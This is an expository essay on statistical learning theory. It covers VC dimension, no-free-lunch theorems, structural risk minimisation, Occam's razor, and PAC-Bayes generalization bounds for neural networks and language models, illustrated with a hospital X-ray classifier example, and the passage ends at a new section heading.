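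For the 100-weight class, the chain allows ĥ to be 30 points worse than the best model, h*. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, by Sterkenburg and Grünwald, proves that the average excess over many samples is at most √(ln|H| / 2m), or 15 points here. This bound is smaller because h* does not depend on the sample, so its training error equals its true error on average. Only the training error of ĥ needs an allowance, because ĥ is chosen using the sample.

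Learning theorists turn the reliability guarantee into a definition. A class is PAC learnable (for "probably approximately correct") if some learning algorithm L and some sample size, depending only on ε and δ, ensure for every source that

P[R(L(S)) ≤ min R(h) + ε] ≥ 1 − δ

where the minimum runs over the models in H. "Approximately" refers to ε and "probably" to 1 − δ. Leslie Valiant introduced the idea in 1984 with a further requirement that the algorithm run efficiently, which Sterkenburg leaves aside. The definition compares the model with the best in its class, so a class can be learnable even if every model in it is poor.

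### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

The seabass class contains infinitely many straight lines, so ln|H| is infinite and the finite-class bound gives no guarantee. But most of those lines pass between the same pictures as other lines do, and so label them identically. The number that matters is therefore how many different ways the class can label a given set of pictures.

A class shatters a set of points if, for every assignment of the two labels to those points, some model in the class produces that assignment. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. If there is no largest set, the dimension is infinite.

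Half-planes, where a straight line divides the plane and either side may be "seabass", have a VC dimension of 3. Three points that form a triangle can be labelled in eight ways. In two of these, all three labels agree, and a line that passes outside the triangle produces them. In the other six, one point differs from the other two, and a line can cut off that corner. Half-planes therefore shatter this set. They can't shatter three points in a row, because no line separates the middle point from both its neighbours, but the definition requires only one shattered set of each size.

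For any four points, there is a labelling that no half-plane produces. Either one point lies inside or on the edge of the triangle formed by the other three, or the four are the corners of a convex quadrilateral. In the first case, label the outer three "seabass" and the remaining point "other". Any half-plane that contains the three corners contains the whole triangle, including the fourth point. In the second case, label two opposite corners "seabass" and the remaining two "other". A line separating the pairs would put the two diagonals on opposite sides, which is impossible because the diagonals cross.

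Counting adjustable numbers is an unreliable way to measure how flexible a class of models is. In one such class, each model labels a number x as 1 when sin(αx) is positive and 0 otherwise. The class has a single adjustable number, α, and looks simpler than the class of half-planes, but it is more flexible. Suppose the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 should be labelled 1, 0 and 1. Setting α to 101π produces these labels, because the sines of 10.1π and 0.101π are positive and the sine of 1.01π is negative. Each further digit of α/π can set the label of one further point (0.0001, 0.00001 and so on), so the class shatters sets of every size and its VC dimension is infinite.

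The VC dimension matters because it limits how many ways a class can label larger samples. Half-planes can label four points in at most 14 of the 16 possible ways, and m points in at most m² − m + 2 ways. For 50,000 pictures, that is about 2.5 billion of the 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings. The natural logarithm of 2.5 billion is under 22, compared with 2,218 for the 100-weight class.

We cannot simply put 22 into the finite-class bound, because the list of labellings depends on which pictures are in the sample. The proof therefore uses a hypothetical second sample of the same size. If a model's training error is far from its true error, it will probably also be far from the model's error on the second sample. Once the two samples are pooled, only finitely many labellings remain, and chance alone decides which pictures belong to which sample. The union bound then applies to the labellings. Using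 a second sample makes the constants worse, and the classic version of the proof gives a 95% gap of about 6.6 points for half-planes and 50,000 pictures.

The fundamental theorem of statistical learning theory brings these notions together. For two-label classification, as Sterkenburg states it, the following are equivalent:

- the class has the uniform convergence property;
- the class is PAC learnable;
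- ERM learns the class in the PAC sense;
- the class has finite VC dimension.

In a quantitative version, the required sample size lies between two constant multiples of (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε², where d is the VC dimension. Halving the tolerance ε quadruples the data required, and doubling d at most about doubles it. These figures cover the worst possible source of data, so real problems often need far less. They also don't show how to find a class that contains a good model.

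### Averaging over every possible world

The no-free-lunch theorems show why mathematics alone cannot supply that class. David Wolpert proved the original versions in the 1990s. A domain of four cases is enough to illustrate them.

Suppose software reduces each X-ray to two yes-or-no features, a thin line near the edge of the lung and a dark patch. There are four kinds of image and 2⁴ = 16 ways to label them as healthy or not. The training sample contains two of the kinds, both healthy. Four labellings agree with the sample, one for each way of labelling the two unseen kinds. The table gives the share of unseen kinds that three algorithms get wrong under each of these four labellings.

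| True labels of the unseen kinds | Algorithm answers healthy, healthy | Algorithm answers collapsed, collapsed | Algorithm answers healthy, collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| healthy, healthy | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| healthy, collapsed | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| collapsed, healthy | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| collapsed, collapsed | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Average | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The first algorithm continues the pattern in the data and the second reverses it, but their averages are the same. The fourth possible pair of answers also averages ½. Wolpert's general theorem also covers noisy labels and larger domains. Every learning algorithm has an expected error of ½ on inputs outside its training sample if one averages evenly over all the ways labels could depend on inputs. Wolpert concluded that "all learning algorithms are equivalent" on average.

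This argument depends mainly on giving every labelling equal weight, which amounts to assuming that a coin toss settles each unseen label. On that assumption, 50,000 healthy lungs would be no evidence about the next similar one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, who call this a universe "in which learning is impossible". Wolpert replied that anyone who prefers a different weighting must justify it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that the burden of proof is his, since he has given no reason to suppose that any probability distribution over possible worlds exists, let alone an even one.

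Wolpert's theorem is compatible with the guarantee for ERM because, under Wolpert's average, even the best model in the class is barely better than guessing. With 1,000 models and 50,000 images, that model would have an average true error above 49%. ERM would come close to it, as the guarantee requires, and still do no better than guessing. Wolpert also counts only inputs outside the training sample, but this is not what reconciles the two results. With 40 yes-or-no features, evenly distributed inputs and fewer than a million training cases, excluding the training inputs changes the error by less than about one in a million on average.

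The conclusion of the theorem's PAC form doesn't average over worlds. If there are at least 2m possible inputs, then for any algorithm that learns from m cases, there is a source on which its expected error is at least ¼ but some other algorithm's error is zero. The proof uses 2m equally likely inputs. A sample of m cases leaves at least half of them unseen. Averaged over all labellings, the algorithm gets half of the unseen inputs wrong, so its average error over all 2m inputs is at least ¼. Some labelling must be at least as bad as the average, and an algorithm that always outputs that labelling makes no mistakes on it.

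The proof averages over all labellings, but its conclusion doesn't depend on their being equally likely. For any algorithm trained on 50,000 images, there is some source over 100,000 possible images on which it errs at least a quarter of the time. The same reasoning shows why a class with infinite VC dimension is not PAC learnable, because for any sample size the class shatters some set twice as large.

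### Justification relative to a class

Wolpert treats a learning algorithm as a function of the data alone. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* replies that empirical risk minimisation (ERM) needs two inputs to produce an output, the data and a hypothesis class. ERM with a fixed class has a built-in bias, and the theorems apply to it. The general method has no such bias, and one can ask how well it uses whatever class it is given.

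Sterkenburg and Grünwald compare empirical risk minimisation (ERM) with its opposite, which returns the model with the most training mistakes. The same mathematics shows that ERM approaches the best model in the class and that its opposite approaches the worst. On a large domain, the opposite method can beat ERM by more than a small margin only when there is too little training data for the guarantees to apply. With enough data, it can win only if the best and worst models are both close to guessing, in which case the choice of method makes little difference. ERM therefore has a justification, relative to a model class, that its opposite lacks.

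This refutes the claim that all algorithms are equally arbitrary, but Hume's sceptic can still ask why anyone should expect the chosen class to contain a good model. The engineers will cite what they know about lungs and scanners, but that knowledge comes from earlier observations, and the sceptic can ask the same question about those. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on the philosophers Elliott Sober and Samir Okasha, who hold that each inductive inference needs some assumption of its own but that no single assumption about nature underlies them all. On this view the assumptions are more modest and easier to discuss, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that the regress remains. In their view, the problem soon stops being specific to machine learning and becomes the general problem of induction.

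The sceptic's question about the class has less force against the other guarantee, that training error is informative. If the class has a small VC dimension and one of its models makes few mistakes on a large sample, the low training error is itself the evidence that the class was good, and the hospital did not need to know this beforehand. In Wolpert's random world the training error would have been near 50%, and the hospital would have noticed. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos, quoted by Sterkenburg, makes a similar point: if a small set of models is selected before the data are seen and "by good fortune" one of them fits, confidence in it is reasonable. Domingos meant this as a limitation, since the theory gives no way to ensure the good fortune, but it is also a strength, because success can be recognised when it occurs. Whatever the class, the sceptic can still attack the assumption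 that training cases and future cases are i.i.d. draws from one source, and the step from a procedure that rarely misleads to confidence in this particular result.

### Letting the data choose the class

The true error of a chosen model is the sum of its approximation error and its estimation error. The approximation error is the lowest true error of any model in the class, and the estimation error is how much the chosen model's true error exceeds that minimum. A richer class usually lowers the approximation error but raises the bound on the estimation error, and an engineer who must choose a class in advance can easily get the balance wrong.

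Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis's method of structural risk minimisation (SRM) handles several classes together. Before seeing the data, the engineers list classes H₁, H₂, H₃ and so on, each with finite VC dimension, and give each a positive weight w such that the weights add up to no more than 1. They then divide the permitted failure probability among the classes, so that class n may fail with probability wₙδ. By the union bound, all the guarantees hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. The gap gₙ for class n is proportional to

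√((dₙ + ln(1/wₙ) + ln(1/δ)) / m)

where dₙ is its VC dimension. SRM returns the model with the smallest sum of training error and gap. The gap acts as a penalty, so a model from a rich class must fit considerably better than one from a modest class to win. Adding such a penalty to the training error is one form of regularisation.

The effect is easiest to see with finite classes, for which the exact bound is available. Suppose hospital A gives equal weight to four classes. The first contains only a model that classifies every lung as healthy, and the other three contain models with 10, 100 and 1,000 weights of 32 bits each. The lowest training errors in the four classes are 3%, 2.4%, 2% and 0.5%, respectively. For simplicity, suppose these stay the same as the sample grows. At δ = 0.05, the sums of training error and penalty are as follows.

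| Class | Training error | Sum with 50,000 images | Sum with 5 million | Sum with 500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always healthy | 3.0% | 3.7% | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| 10 weights | 2.4% | 7.2% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| 100 weights | 2.0% | 16.9% | 3.5% | 2.1% |
| 1,000 weights | 0.5% | 47.6% | 5.2% | 1.0% |

With 50,000 images, SRM would choose the program that misses every patient. With 5 million it would choose one with 10 weights, and with 500 million, one with 1,000. It is sensible to move to richer classes as evidence accumulates, but penalties taken straight from worst-case theory can make SRM far too cautious at realistic sample sizes. Sterkenburg notes the related problem that, in practice, often only loose upper bounds on the VC dimension are available.

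The same three steps as for ERM give SRM its own reliability guarantee. If h* is the best model in any of the listed classes and n* is the first class that contains it, then with probability at least 1 − δ

R(ĥ) ≤ R(h*) + 2g for class n*

Statisticians call this an oracle bound because only an oracle who knew the source could say which class contains the best model, and therefore how large the gap is. SRM does nearly as well as ERM would have done if the oracle had named that class beforehand. The hospital cannot calculate this bound, but it can still calculate the ceiling on its chosen model's error, such as the 2.9% in the table. The listed classes may together have infinite VC dimension, as the polynomial curves of all degrees do. SRM can still handle them because it meets a weaker standard than PAC learning, called nonuniform learnability, in which the sample size needed depends on the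 best model.

The bound applies only if the engineer lists the candidate models before drawing the training sample. After training, an engineer could always list only the model that happened to fit perfectly and claim the tiny penalty of a one-model class. That claim would be invalid because the bound concerns the probability of drawing a misleading sample for a list that already exists.

### Does the theory support Occam's razor?

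Occam's razor is the advice to prefer simple hypotheses, and SRM seems to follow it. The philosophical problem is to explain why simplicity should help prediction unless the world is simple. Sterkenburg gave a first answer in 2025, a means-ends argument that he calls the core argument. Anyone who wants the two guarantees for ERM must use a class of finite VC dimension, and a lower dimension gives stronger guarantees. One should want these guarantees, so one should keep the class as simple as one's knowledge of the problem allows.

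Simplicity here is a property of a whole class of models. A class of three very complicated functions is still simple, because it can fit few patterns. Earlier writers had tried to judge individual hypotheses by the length of their descriptions. There are few short descriptions, so a class of models with short descriptions must be small, and the guarantees for it are good. But Judea Pearl pointed out in 1978 that any equally small class has equally good guarantees, even if its models have long descriptions. Description length, unlike VC dimension, also depends on the language used to describe the models. The same model may take one line in one language and a page in another.

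Some theorists deny that low VC dimension is a form of simplicity. Vapnik associated Occam's razor with counting parameters, and suggested dropping the principle because the family of sine curves has one parameter but infinite VC dimension. Sterkenburg replies that a family of curves able to fit almost anything is complex in an ordinary sense. This seems right, but it means his conclusion doesn't support a scientist who prefers a single elegant equation to a single ugly one.

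Taken to its limit, the core argument implies that one should choose a class with only one model, which leaves nothing to learn. Engineers must use prior knowledge to counter this preference for small classes, and when they know little, the class they need may be too rich for useful bounds. Sterkenburg therefore extended the argument in 2026 from the choice of a class to the learning itself. According to the extended argument, one should give up some fit for simplicity, because SRM's guarantees for a rich collection of classes require it and one should want those guarantees.

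He admits that the first of these premises is not quite a theorem, but he does prove that ERM cannot provide even the weaker guarantee if the collection as a whole has infinite VC dimension. The proof uses a source whose labels agree with some reference model two-thirds of the time and are otherwise noise. ERM fits the noise on inputs that appear only once. For every large enough sample size, there is such a source on which ERM does worse than the reference model by at least 1/48, with probability above 1/45. The proof leaves open whether a method that never explicitly trades fit for simplicity, perhaps cross-validation, could match SRM.

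The most serious objection comes from a 2022 paper by Falco Bargagli Stoffi, Gustavo Cevolani and Giorgio Gnecco, which Sterkenburg discusses at length. It compares ERM on the union of a simple and a complex class with SRM on the same two classes kept separate. Its bound on the sample size needed to select the right class is better for SRM if the data come from a model in the simple class plus noise, but better for ERM if they come from the complex class. A preference for simplicity would then help only when the truth is simple, and a justification that assumed a simple truth would be circular. The philosopher John Norton similarly holds that appeals to simplicity stand in for particular facts about the subject under study.

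Sterkenburg notes that these are upper bounds, so they do not settle how fast either method learns in a given case. His main reply is that SRM can gain much more than it can lose. With 100 nested classes of VC dimensions 1 to 100, equal weights and δ = 0.05, SRM has the better reliability bound for 95 of the classes. The gap in its bound is about 44% smaller than the gap for ERM on the largest class if the best model lies in class 25, and about 2% larger if the best model appears only in class 100. Choosing SRM for this reason does not require believing that the truth is simple, since a strategy, as Grünwald put it in a 2007 book, cannot be true or false, only "clever" or "stupid".

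It matters little that the extra loss is small if ERM's bound was already too weak to use, as Sterkenburg recognises. Here he relies on training error being informative. If SRM picks a model from an early class and its training error is low, the hospital has reason to go ahead. If the error is high, or if SRM reaches a tolerable fit only far down the list, the hospital has reason to think that the list was poor and to start again. This gives the engineers a good reason to begin with small classes even if they don't believe that the truth lies in them. However, if they draw up a new list after studying the same data, the original bound does not cover it, so they need either fresh cases or a share of δ reserved for a planned second attempt.

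The reply removes the circularity, but engineers must still choose how to order the classes. A list that begins with small classes of bizarre models has the same low penalties as one that begins with straight lines, and betting on it risks just as little. The bet is much less likely to succeed, though, for reasons that come from knowledge of fish or lungs. Norton is therefore right about what makes a particular ordering successful, and Sterkenburg is right that trading fit for simplicity can be reasonable before anyone knows whether the ordering will succeed.

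Sterkenburg limits his conclusion to prediction from a stable source and accepts that it does not fully explain the role of simplicity in science. He also makes no claim about techniques such as early stopping, in which engineers stop training a neural network before it fits the sample as closely as it could. A larger difficulty is that engineers now get good predictions from extremely rich classes without any explicit penalty for complexity. He leaves the consequences for later work.

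## Do learning-theory bounds cover large neural networks?

Neural networks often have millions of weights, so the class of models that one of them can represent is enormous. Suppose hospital A's network has ten million weights of 32 bits each. The class then contains up to 2³²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ models, a number whose natural logarithm is about 222 million. With 50,000 training images, the finite-class bound on the gap between training error and true error is

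√(222,000,000 / 100,000) ≈ 47

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this bound gives the hospital no information, and learning theorists call it vacuous. The hospital would need more than 110 million images for the formula to give a gap below 1, and about 1.1 trillion for a gap of one percentage point. Yet networks of this size often do well after training on tens of thousands of images.

The calculation may count far too many models. Engineers usually train networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights in small steps, each reducing the error on a few training examples. If SGD can reach only a small part of the class, the ordinary theory might apply to that part.

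### Networks that memorise random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this idea on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures in ten categories. They replaced every training label with a random one, so that there was nothing to learn, and trained several networks with the same settings they had used for the real labels. The table gives their results without explicit regularisation. All four networks fitted the training pictures perfectly on the real labels.

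| Network | Weights | Real labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories. Training took only a small constant factor longer on random labels than on real ones.

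Data with random labels are still i.i.d., and the Inception network trained on them had a gap of about 90 points between training and test accuracy. Any bound that holds for every i.i.d. source, and depends only on the network's design, the training method and the sample size, must therefore allow a gap of about 90 points on the real labels too. This rules out explanations based on VC dimension or on uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example can change the result in the worst case. SGD also cannot be confined to a small class of functions, because a small class could not have fitted the random labels.

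Explicit regularisation does not account for the difference either. Randomly cropping the images and penalising large weights raised Inception's test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%. But the experiment does not rule out bounds that depend on the actual labels or on the trained weights.

### Counting only the models that training produces

One could apply uniform convergence only to the models that SGD produces from real data. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested the strictest version of this restriction, keeping only the models that an algorithm returns on typical samples from one source. They built examples in which all these models have a very low true error, but uniform convergence still gives a bound close to 1.

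Their simplest example is a linear classifier. Each case has a label of +1 or −1, a few features that reveal the label, and very many that are pure noise. Training takes a single gradient step from zero, which sets the weights to the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. The classifier multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results, and outputs the sign of the total.

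With the scales that Nagarajan and Kolter chose, the informative features contribute 4 towards the correct answer in every case. On a training case, the noise features contribute about 32 more, because the weights contain a copy of that case's noise. On a new case, the noise features contribute zero on average. With 1,024 noise features per training case, the standard deviation of their contribution is 1, so the classifier errs on about three new cases in 100,000.

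If we reverse the sign of every noise feature in the training sample, the classifier gets every case wrong, because the informative features still contribute 4 but the copied noise now subtracts about 32. The noise is symmetric, so this mirror-image sample was as likely to be drawn as the original. Under uniform convergence we can set aside 5% of samples, but they must be the same 5% for all models. For at least 90% of samples, both the sample and its mirror image then remain. Almost every trained model therefore has a true error near zero but an error of 100% on some sample that we have not set aside.

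This is all consistent with the fundamental theorem, which establishes that uniform convergence is necessary for learning a class under every possible source. As *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out, a particular algorithm can still generalise on a particular source without uniform convergence.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a network with 100,000 hidden units, trained in the usual way to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lay on. They moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified all the moved points, although its error on fresh points was low and fell as the training sample grew.

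These problems are artificial, and the argument concerns two-sided bounds and does not cover training with explicit regularisation. A hospital fears that the true error is higher than the training error, but on the mirror-image sample the true error is far lower than the error on that sample. The argument might not apply to a truly one-sided bound, though Nagarajan and Kolter know of no existing technique that provides one.

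They also found a problem in a more ordinary setting, networks trained on handwritten digits. When they trained on one example at a time, quadrupling the data cut the test error by about 45% but made some published bounds about 2.6 times larger. The problem was less severe when each training step used more examples. Still, a theory whose bound rises while the error falls leaves out something important about how the network learns.

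### Fitting noise without harm

Statisticians used to treat a perfect fit to noisy data as a warning of poor predictions, but Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier memorises noise and still predicts well. In 2020 Bartlett and colleagues proved that linear regression can also fit noisy data perfectly and predict almost as well as possible, which they called benign overfitting. This requires the data to vary slightly in very many directions that hardly matter for prediction. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes a later analysis that splits the fitted function into a simple part, which is useful for prediction, and a "spiky" part, which fits the noise.

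Double descent is a related finding. In 2019 Belkin and colleagues made several kinds of model steadily larger. Test error first fell and then rose, as textbooks predict, until the model was just large enough to fit the training data perfectly. Beyond that size, test error fell again. Wilson (2025) points out in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that physicists had reported such curves thirty years earlier.

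Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. In this example, there are 100 training cases whose features are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. The model is the least-squares fit or, if several fits are perfect, the one with the smallest weights. The table shows how much label noise adds to the average squared error on new cases, as a multiple of the noise's variance.

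| Number of features | Error added by noise |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10.0 |
| 100 | infinite |
| 110 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

With 100 features, only one setting of the weights fits the data perfectly, and it may need huge weights to reproduce the noise. With 1,000 features, many settings fit perfectly, and the one with the smallest weights spreads the noise thinly across all the features. Small weights also capture less of any real pattern, so the total error falls only if that pattern lies mainly in directions in which the data vary strongly.

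When a network fits its training data perfectly, label noise limits how small any bound on the gap between its training error and true error can be. If labels are so noisy that even the best model errs on 2.1% of cases, a network with no training errors has a gap of at least 2.1 points, however large the sample. Classical theory would suggest instead that the gap shrinks to zero as the data grow. A hospital could still use a guarantee that the error is below 3%, so Sterkenburg and colleagues' conclusion that such bounds are vacuous seems too strong.

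### Weighting models instead of counting them

The most successful bounds for networks do not depend on the size of the class. Structural risk minimisation gives each class of models a weight and divides the permitted failure probability accordingly. If engineers instead give each individual model h such a weight, P(h), before seeing the data, the same argument shows that with probability at least 1 − δ, for all models at once,

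R(h) ≤ R_S(h) + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

The engineers can base the weights P(h) on a file format, setting P(h) to 2⁻ᵇ if a code fixed in advance stores h in b bits. Hospital A's trained network takes up 40 million bytes. If the engineers managed to compress it to 900 bytes, the gap would be at most 22 points with 50,000 images.

Specifying one exact network is often wasteful, because many nearby settings of the weights work about equally well. PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, take advantage of this. Training produces a probability distribution Q over models, and each prediction uses a model drawn at random from Q. The cost depends on how far Q has moved from the distribution P chosen before the data arrived. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures this distance:

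KL(Q‖P) = the average, over models drawn from Q, of ln(Q(h)/P(h))

In one standard form, the theorem says that with probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q at once,

R(Q) ≤ R_S(Q) + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / 2m)

where R(Q) and R_S(Q) are the true and training errors averaged over Q.

For a fixed model, let Δ be the gap between its two errors. The average of exp(2mΔ²) over all possible samples is at most 2√m. Since P does not depend on the sample, this also holds after averaging over models drawn from P. By Markov's inequality, the P-average of exp(2mΔ²) is at most 2√m/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. To get from P to Q, the proof uses the fact that, for any function f of the models, the Q-average of f is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the P-average of exp(f). The bound follows from setting f = 2mΔ² and applying the rule that the square of an average never exceeds the average of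 the squares.

Suppose the divergence is 5,000 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), m is 50,000 and δ is 0.05. The logarithmic term is only 9.1, so the bound exceeds the training error by √(5,009/100,000), or about 0.22. If Q makes no training errors, a sharper version of the theorem puts the true error below about 9.5%. For a network with ten million weights, 5,000 nats is an average of 0.0005 nats per weight. Training must therefore leave nearly every weight almost as uncertain as it was under P, which is possible only if random changes to the weights hardly affect the network's answers.

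P is usually called a prior, but unlike a Bayesian prior, it does not have to express anyone's beliefs. Wilson stresses that a badly chosen P makes the bound loose without making it false.

### What researchers changed to get useful bounds

*Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) gives informative bounds for networks with millions of weights and only tens of thousands of training examples. The guarantee covers a network whose weights are drawn at random from a distribution, which Dziugaite and Roy chose by minimising the PAC-Bayes bound. According to Wilson, their bounds were informative for handwritten digits with real labels and vacuous for digits with random labels. The method therefore distinguishes these two cases, which VC dimension cannot do.

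In 2022 Lotfi and colleagues, including Wilson, reached a more impressive figure by compressing networks. Their method restricts the weights to a space with far fewer dimensions than the full network. For a model with millions of weights, they showed with 95% confidence that the error on CIFAR-10 is at most 16.6%, where guessing would give 90%. Under the sharper PAC-Bayes formula, even a network with no training errors would have to fit into about 1,600 bytes to get this bound. The guarantee covers only the compressed network, although Wilson says such networks often perform nearly as well as the originals.

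The bounds need further changes to cover language models. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one), and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This penalty has no upper limit, but Hoeffding's inequality requires one. Tokens in the same text are also far from independent. Later work by Lotfi, Finzi, Wilson and others adapts the bounds to handle both problems.

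Language models are easier to cover in one respect, because many have fewer weights than training tokens. Suppose there are 20 tokens per weight, and engineers round each weight to 4 bits after training. If we ignore the dependence between tokens, the finite-class formula gives √(4 × 0.69 / 40), or 0.26, for a model of any size. But this is a fraction of the range of possible penalties. If the range were 15 nats, the gap could be as large as 3.9 nats, which is more than a good model's average penalty.

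In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) derive a bound that depends on how much the penalty varies from token to token. This variance falls as models grow. So does the performance lost by rounding the weights, which is a much milder change than squeezing a network into a couple of kilobytes. The number of weights per token stays roughly constant if developers divide their computing budget efficiently between model size and data. The bound therefore improves with scale, in line with what developers observe.

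### Certifying a network and explaining its success

If hospital A only wants a guarantee for its network, an ordinary held-out test is better than any of these bounds. With 10,000 held-out images, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 1.4 points for the uncompressed network that the hospital will use. A bound computed from the training data needs no held-out labelled cases, but at 16.6% it is loose. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) adds that a held-out test only measures performance after training and gives little insight into why an algorithm generalises. A good theory should predict which networks will generalise.

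Complexity measures have a poor record by that standard. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained over 10,000 networks and compared more than 40 such measures with the networks' actual performance. Some looked promising, while others failed surprisingly. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined 24 measures under many conditions and found that each one, in at least one condition, always got the direction of the change in generalisation wrong.

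Gastpar and colleagues prove that part of this failure is unavoidable. Suppose a class of models can label 100,000 images in every possible way, and an algorithm sees about half of them. One algorithm happens to favour the true labelling and returns it, so its true error is zero. Another picks at random among all the labellings that fit the sample, and its average true error is at least 25%. When the true labelling is random, the two algorithms produce each combination of sample and model equally often. A bound computed from only the sample and the model has the same value for both algorithms, so it must often be wrong by at least 12.5 percentage points for one of them. Using a full description of the algorithm to compute the bound helps, but they prove that if an algorithm learns some data sources well, no bound for it can be tight for all sources.

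Wilson nevertheless argues that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". In his view, a good learner combines a very flexible class of models with a mild preference for simple ones, and PAC-Bayes theory has covered this combination for decades. He illustrates this with a polynomial of degree 150 whose higher terms carry heavier penalties. It fits simple data with a simple curve but can also fit pure noise. He reports that larger networks often compress to smaller files after training than smaller networks do. He also cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until a network fitted its training data. The resulting networks generalised about as well as those trained by SGD. This suggests that most weight settings that fit the data give simple solutions, and that SGD needs no special tendency towards such solutions to find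 them.

The two positions are mathematically compatible. Gastpar and colleagues rule out a bound that is tight for every algorithm and source, but they say that a particular bound may be tight for a particular network, which is all Wilson needs. They also say that such a bound must assume some restriction on the sources, and Wilson assumes one when he holds that real data tend to have short descriptions.

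Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that the explanation depends entirely on this assumption. The classical theory links simple classes to a small gap whatever the world is like, but it has no corresponding theorem for a simple single model. PAC-Bayes bounds do apply to single models, but they are tight only if the models that fit the data happen to have high weight under P. This objection seems right. The theorem holds whichever models get the shortest codes, just as structural risk minimisation works with any order of classes, so it does not explain why a model with a short code should fit the data.

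Wilson answers the worry about codes by arguing that translating from one programming language to another adds only a few kilobytes, which is negligible beside terabytes of data. This works for large language models but not for CIFAR-10. With 50,000 pictures, one extra kilobyte adds about 5,700 nats, which by itself would put the simple bound at 24 percentage points, so the choice of language determines whether the bound is useful.

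Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to fill the gap. They find the assumption that the world is simple too sweeping to explain much. They see more promise in assumptions limited to particular kinds of task, and in studying how people collect and organise data, since those choices may let a network learn simple patterns. For chest X-rays, that would mean identifying which regularities in lungs, scanners and radiologists' labels allow a small description to do well.

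## What does a Bayesian analysis justify?

In a Bayesian analysis, the prior usually expresses someone's beliefs, whereas the corresponding weights P(h) in a PAC-Bayes bound need not. The analysis produces a probability that answers the hospital's actual question, given the data it has.

Take the miss rate p, the share of collapsed lungs that hospital A's classifier overlooks. The analyst begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of p. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data at each value of p, which for 300 collapsed lungs without a miss is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Bayes' theorem multiplies the two:

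posterior(p) ∝ prior(p) × likelihood(p)

The sign ∝ means that the right-hand side must still be rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. With a uniform prior, which treats all values of p alike, the posterior probability that the miss rate exceeds u is (1 − u)³⁰¹. This falls to 5% at u = 0.99%, so the analyst can say that the miss rate is below 0.99% with probability 95%. The rule of three gave almost the same bound, but its 95% described repeated tests.

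The analyst averages p over the posterior to get the probability that the classifier will miss the next collapsed lung, which is 1/302, or 0.33%. Statisticians call this posterior prediction.

### Two priors, one set of X-rays

Another common prior is the Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, whose density is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)). It gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior does. The table compares the two priors using hospital A's two counts.

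| Result | Uniform prior | Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior |
|---|---|---|
| No misses in 300: 95% upper bound on the miss rate | 0.99% | 0.64% |
| No misses in 300: chance of missing the next collapse | 0.33% | 0.17% |
| No misses in 300: probability that the miss rate is below 0.1% | 26% | 56% |
| 200 errors in 10,000: 95% interval for the error rate | 1.74% to 2.29% | 1.74% to 2.29% |

The 200 errors rule out almost every rate outside a narrow range, and neither prior varies much within that range. When there are no misses, every rate between zero and about 1% remains plausible, and the priors differ most over those rates. Before the test, the Beta prior already gave rates below 0.1% about twenty times as much probability as the uniform prior did.

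An analyst can get almost any bound by choosing the prior. To claim a miss rate below 0.1% with 95% probability after only 300 collapsed lungs, she needs a prior equivalent to having already seen about 2,700 others without a miss. If the hospital has such experience, she should use it. If not, the bound comes from her opinion, and readers need to know that. For rare failures, it is sensible to report the result under several priors.

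### The argument from coherence

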